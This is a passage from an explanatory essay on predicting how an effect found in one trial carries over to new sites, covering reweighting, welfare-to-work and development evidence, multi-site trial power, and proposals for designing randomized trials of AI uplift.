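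This worry seems justified. A model could halve the time an expert team needs without replacing anyone on it, and Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could probably speed up such teams and materially improve their chances of success. An uplift trial designed only to test whether generalists can match specialists would miss that effect.

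## Predicting an effect at a new site

Someone who wants to apply a trial's result elsewhere usually has the trial's data and a few facts about the people at the new site. The standard way to combine them is reweighting, which gives more weight to trial participants who resemble the people at the new site. When researchers checked this method on welfare-to-work data, it removed surprisingly little of the difference between sites.

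### How reweighting works

Researchers sort people into types by characteristics they have measured, such as education and past earnings. Then

predicted effect at the new site = Σ (share of type x at the new site) × (effect on type x in the trial)

Suppose a training trial enrolled 1,000 people, of whom 800 had a high school diploma. Training raised earnings by $1,000 for people with a diploma and by $200 for the rest, so the average effect was $840. At a new site, 30 percent of people have a diploma. The predicted effect there is 0.3 × $1,000 + 0.7 × $200 = $440.

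Multiplying each participant's data by a weight gives the same answer. The weight is the type's share at the new site divided by its share in the trial, or 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 for people with a diploma and 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5 for people without one. The prediction now depends heavily on 200 people, so it is less precise. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

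Here it is about 390, so the reweighted trial is roughly as informative as an ordinary trial with 390 people.

The first of the method's two assumptions is that people of the same measured type would benefit equally, on average, in both places. This fails if some unmeasured feature of the site, such as a gifted manager, changes the effect. Random assignment within the trial doesn't help, because researchers can't randomly assign people to towns. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler note in *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) that many methods for generalizing results depend on an assumption of this kind, which recent empirical work has called into question.

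The second assumption, called overlap, is that every type of person at the new site also appears in the trial. If everyone in the trial had a diploma, researchers could not estimate the program's effect on people without one by reweighting the sample. The same problem arises with local conditions. A trial in a county with 5 percent unemployment has no participants who looked for work where unemployment was 12 percent.

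### Predicting San Diego from three other programs

Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer tested reweighting on four randomized trials of welfare-to-work programs from the 1980s. They used the trials in Arkansas, Baltimore and Virginia to predict the results in San Diego, then compared the predictions with the actual results. They chose San Diego partly because they expected it to be the hardest of the four to predict.

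To improve overlap, they kept only women whose children were all at least six years old. They adjusted for education, race, marital status, number of children, earnings in each of the previous four quarters, and local employment and pay. They also predicted the earnings of the control group and the trainees separately, which helps locate the source of an error. If the control group's earnings are predictable but the trainees' are not, the programs probably differed in some way the data on people and local conditions did not capture.

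| San Diego group | Actual average earnings | Error using regression | Error using reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group, year 1 | $1,770 | $140 | $140 |
| Trainees, year 1 | $2,080 | $290 | $320 |
| Control group, year 2 | $2,280 | $20 | $50 |
| Trainees, year 2 | $2,860 | $180 | $250 |

The predictions for the control group were fairly good. The errors for trainees were larger, and they matter because San Diego's program raised earnings by only about $300 in the first year. The pattern is less certain in the second year, when chance could explain the errors for trainees too. Predictions of employment were also less consistent than predictions of earnings.

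The most likely explanation is that the content of "training" differed between sites. Arkansas spent $118 per trainee, mostly on group job search, while San Diego spent $919 and also taught job skills. But spending does not reliably predict a site's effect either. Baltimore spent $953 per trainee, and its estimated first-year effect was a loss of $100.

Using several sites improved the prediction. The adjusted prediction for San Diego's control group in the first year was off by at least $570 when it was based on Arkansas alone, compared with $140 when it was based on all three sites. Baltimore alone did about as well as the three together, but nobody could have known that without the San Diego results.

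### Reweighting the 59 welfare offices

In *Is It Who You Are or Where You Are?*, Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2023) examined why effects had varied across the 59 welfare offices. They reweighted each office's results so that all 59 had the same mix of clients on 23 characteristics. If differences in client mix explained the variation in effects, reweighting should have reduced it.

Reweighting did not shrink the differences between offices. The outcome was whether a person had worked at any time in the two years after random assignment, and the programs raised the share who had from 57.6 to 62.9 percent. Across the offices, τ was 5.5 percentage points before reweighting and 6.0 points after it. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so this is better evidence of no change than of an increase. In the first version of the paper, Lu and colleagues (2021) estimated that client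 characteristics explained about 10 percent of the variation. Both results suggest that most of the variation came from the offices themselves or from unrecorded client characteristics.

This makes the effect at a sixtieth office hard to predict. A forecast would typically be off by 5 or 6 points, even with a perfect estimate of the average gain (about 5.3 points) and full data on the office's clients. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one office in six would have a negative effect. Opower's early results were also a weak guide to later sites, and detailed household data did not improve the predictions.

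Reweighting also reduced the median office's effective sample size from 729 people to 181, and at one office it fell to 18. The drop was largest in Florida, where most clients were new applicants with recent earnings, unlike those in the other two experiments. Before reweighting, Florida's program seemed the least effective of the three. Afterward, its estimated effect was higher but very uncertain, because it depended on the few Florida clients who resembled clients elsewhere.

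Few trials are large enough for this kind of analysis. In simulations with 15 sites and about 230 people at each, Lu and colleagues found that reweighting had much less advantage over using the unadjusted results. Most AI uplift studies are far smaller.

### How well one development study predicts the next

A cruder approach is to assume that a program will have the same effect at a new site as it had at the last one. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, examined how well this works for aid programs in poor countries. Her data cover 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of program, according to *Generalisability*, a chapter in an online guide to trial design. Someone using past results to predict whether a similar study would find a positive or negative effect would be right 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

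In an earlier presentation, Vivalt (2019) put this figure at 67 percent. The typical error in predicting the size of an effect was more than twice the average effect. Predictions of direction were right at least 90 percent of the time for only a few combinations of program and outcome, such as bed nets and malaria, or cash payments tied to schooling and enrollment. For small loans and financial education, they were barely better than chance. Only about 9 percent of the variation in results came from sampling error, so larger studies would not have made the results agree much more closely.

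The direction of an effect is easiest to predict when the average effect is large compared with τ. For programs with large, consistent effects, Vivalt estimated a 98 percent chance of getting the direction right, compared with 53 percent for programs with small, variable effects. A forecaster can therefore be more confident that an AI tool will help at a new firm if it has helped a lot, and by similar amounts, at several others.

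These figures are probably too pessimistic for a single AI tool. Two "microfinance" programs may have less in common than two firms using the same chatbot, and about a quarter of the evaluations were not randomized. Effects were more predictable across the welfare offices, which ran broadly similar programs in one country. The average effect on earnings was $878, with a τ of $771, so a forecast that the next office would raise earnings would be right about 87 percent of the time.

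Vivalt found that government-run programs had smaller effects than programs run by academics or charities, as in the Kenyan teacher experiment, and that accounting for such study characteristics appreciably reduced the unexplained variation.

A confidence interval from one study does not include this variation between places. In *Uncertainty in Empirical Economics*, Schorfheide and You (2025) used estimates from earlier studies to predict estimates from later ones, and found that the uncertainty that researchers had reported did not match how often the predictions came true.

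### More people or more sites

A researcher planning a trial can reduce this problem by using more sites. Weiss and colleagues give a formula for the smallest average effect that a multi-site trial can reliably detect:

minimum detectable effect = M × √{[τ² + (1 − ρ)(1 − R²)σ² / (n × T × (1 − T))] / J}

J is the number of sites, n is the number of people at each, and T is the share of them in the program group. σ is the standard deviation of the outcome among individuals. ρ is the share of the outcome's variance that lies between sites, and R² is the share of the remaining variance that researchers can predict from data collected beforehand. The square root is the standard error of the average effect across sites. M is the number of standard errors the true effect must equal for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. M depends on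 J − 1, and is about 2.8 with many sites and 3.2 with nine.

Adding people at each site shrinks only the second term in the square brackets, while adding sites also shrinks the part of the error that comes from τ. With 75 people per site and typical values for the other quantities, Weiss and colleagues calculate that detecting an average effect of 0.10 SD takes 27 sites if τ is 0.04 SD and 46 if τ is 0.16 SD. They found a τ of 0.16 SD for second-year reading scores in charter middle schools.

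Now take 153 people, the number in Active Site's laboratory trial, and suppose that the outcome has an individual standard deviation of 1, τ is 0.16 SD, half of the people get AI, and nothing else predicts the outcome. (Active Site's main outcome was whether people completed the tasks, so this is an illustration rather than a reanalysis.)

| Design | Standard error for the average across sites |
|---|---|
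| 153 people at one site | 0.23 SD |
| 51 people at each of three sites | 0.19 SD |
| 17 people at each of nine sites | 0.17 SD |
| 10,000 people at one site | 0.16 SD |

For one site, the calculation is √(0.16² + 1 / (153 × 0.25)) = 0.23. For nine sites with 17 people each, it is √{[0.16² + 1 / (17 × 0.25)] / 9} = 0.17. A single-site trial would need about 1,200 people to match the precision of 153 people spread over nine sites.

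The team running the single-site trial would report a standard error of 0.16 SD rather than 0.23 SD, because their data contain no information about τ. Suppose they find an effect of 0.30 SD. AI might have an average effect of 0.30 SD everywhere, or it might have an average effect of 0.10 SD and work unusually well in this laboratory. Both cases would produce the same data, however many people took part. In the formula, J − 1 is zero for a single site, and M does not exist.

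In their study of one software company, He and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Every developer there had the same budget rules, training and review policy, so only a comparison across companies could show how much those factors mattered.

Nine sites with 17 people each would still estimate τ poorly. The nine estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.49 SD from chance alone, and a τ of 0.16 SD would raise that only to 0.51. The average effect would have to be at least about 0.54 SD for the trial to detect it reliably. Spreading a small trial over many sites gives a better estimate of the average, but learning how much sites differ requires many people at each one. Nine laboratories also cost far more to equip and supervise than one, so a small team may reasonably settle for two or three.

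### Choosing sites on purpose

Drawing sites at random protects against bias, but a random draw of three firms could easily be three banks. Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues (2024), in *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem*, propose choosing sites so that every place where the policy might apply is similar in measured characteristics to at least one of them. After the trial, each place uses the result from the trial site it most resembles.

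Suppose six firms are considering a coding assistant, and their code averages 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 years old. Code age is a sensible characteristic to compare, since AI raised output more in newer code at the company that He and colleagues studied. If the trial can include two firms, the best choices are those with code aged 2 and 11 years. The differences in code age between each firm and its nearest trial site then add up to 4 years. If the two firms with the newest code volunteer instead, the differences add up to 28 years, and the firms with old code have no useful guide.

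With more sites and characteristics, the calculation needs a computer, but Montiel Olea and colleagues took only a few seconds on a laptop to choose up to 10 sites from 41 using 13 characteristics. They also describe two alternatives. Egami and Lee choose sites that can be averaged to resemble the target sites, and Gechter and colleagues start from prior beliefs about where the policy will work.

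The k-median method protects against the worst case only if similar sites have similar effects. The welfare offices show that this condition can fail, because their effects still differed after their clients were made alike. The characteristics that matter may be ones nobody measures before a trial, such as how well managers train their staff. The chosen sites can also refuse, as most of the JTPA agencies did. Deliberate choice is still better than taking the first volunteers, because it at least ensures variety in the characteristics researchers can observe.

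### Proposals for AI trials

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people, interviewed 16 researchers in July and August 2025, and organized the answers into nine problems and nine solutions. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company, so the list may miss problems that arise inside firms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, contains 33 guidelines for designing and reporting trials. Many of the proposals address problems that social experiments had decades earlier.

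| Problem in social experiments | Proposal for AI trials | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Control groups had different alternatives | Agree on standard control conditions | The alternatives keep changing |
| Programs changed during the study | Fix the model version | The developer has to cooperate |
| Participants differed from the people of interest | Measure AI skill and expertise beforehand | Reweighting misses unmeasured differences |
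| Sites refused to deny people a service | Study phased rollouts | The control group soon gets AI too |
| A lucky site looked exceptional | Require stronger statistical evidence | Trials need more people |

The proposal on control groups would have helped with Head Start, where many control children attended other preschools. If every biology trial compared AI with the same set of search tools, differences between results would be easier to interpret. But one researcher warned of a "boiling frog" problem. If each new model is compared only with the tools people already have, each improvement looks small even when the total is large. A second comparison with a fixed earlier baseline, like Anthropic's from 2023, would avoid this.

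Keeping the same model version throughout a trial prevents the kind of mid-study change that occurred in Florida, where budget cuts altered the program. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between groups stays fair, but the trial then measures the effect of a changing product. An update that reaches only some participants is worse because people in the same group then get different treatments.

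Phased rollouts are the most promising of these ideas for studying many sites. Companies often cannot give everybody a new tool at once, so randomizing the order adds little burden and nobody has to give up a tool they already have. If a firm randomizes within each office, it gets a separate estimate for each one, much as in the welfare experiments. The order has to be random, or at least unrelated to who would benefit. A six-week rollout, like the one at the electronics manufacturer that tested Copilot, leaves little time to measure effects.

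The guidelines do less to address differences between sites. They call for researchers to define the population of interest and to state where their findings should not be applied, which is useful but does not show what would happen in those places. They also call for τ², but use it to mean variation between individuals rather than between sites. None of the 33 guidelines requires a second site.

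Kelly and colleagues recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims, instead of the usual 0.05, and planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 SD. Their demand for stronger evidence could draw resources away from additional sites. A trial would need about 435 people to detect an effect of 0.35 SD reliably at that threshold, four times the median sample size in the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed. If all 435 were at one site and τ were 0.16 SD, the standard error for the average across sites would be 0.19 SD, larger than with 153 people spread across nine sites. The stricter threshold protects against false positives, but a true effect at one site can still poorly predict the effect at another.

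Fade-out also gets little attention. The guidelines list skill loss among the harms researchers should record, and note that it may appear only after people stop using AI. They do not specify how long a trial should follow people to detect it.

### Models that change before results appear

None of these proposals solves the problem of models that change before a trial's results appear. Fixing the model version makes the trial cleaner, but most people may be using something else by the time the results are out. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines leave this problem unsolved.

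Reweighting cannot predict the effect of a newer AI model either, because the overlap assumption fails completely. Researchers can give more weight to experienced programmers if the trial included some, but nobody in a 2025 trial used a 2026 model. Social experiments also had to predict later effects from earlier results, and local job markets changed in the meantime, but a job-search class was still much the same five years later.

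Users change as well. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that the same people would perform differently six months later because they would be more familiar with LLMs. Another distinguished between how well people can use a model today and how well they will use it a few years after its release. Safety decisions often depend on that later performance, but a trial with brief training measures only how well people can use the model now.

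Collecting data continuously helps less than it might seem. He and colleagues followed developers through several model releases, but they could estimate a new model's effect only by comparing AI users with non-users, and fewer non-users remained after each release.

Faster trials would reduce the delay. One researcher suggested using AI agents in place of people in pilot studies, which could reveal a badly designed task before anyone recruits participants. That could save weeks, but agents may not make the same mistakes as people. An uplift study needs new participants for each new model, while an existing benchmark only has to be rerun.

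Another option is to include several models in the same trial, which gives a direct estimate of how much a newer model adds. METR's pilot did this on a small scale with two Anthropic models. But dividing 153 people among a control group and three models leaves about 38 in each group, which raises the standard error for a comparison between any two groups to about 0.23 SD, from 0.16 SD with two groups. Three models also give only two estimates of the change from one model to the next, which is little evidence for predicting the change to a fourth.
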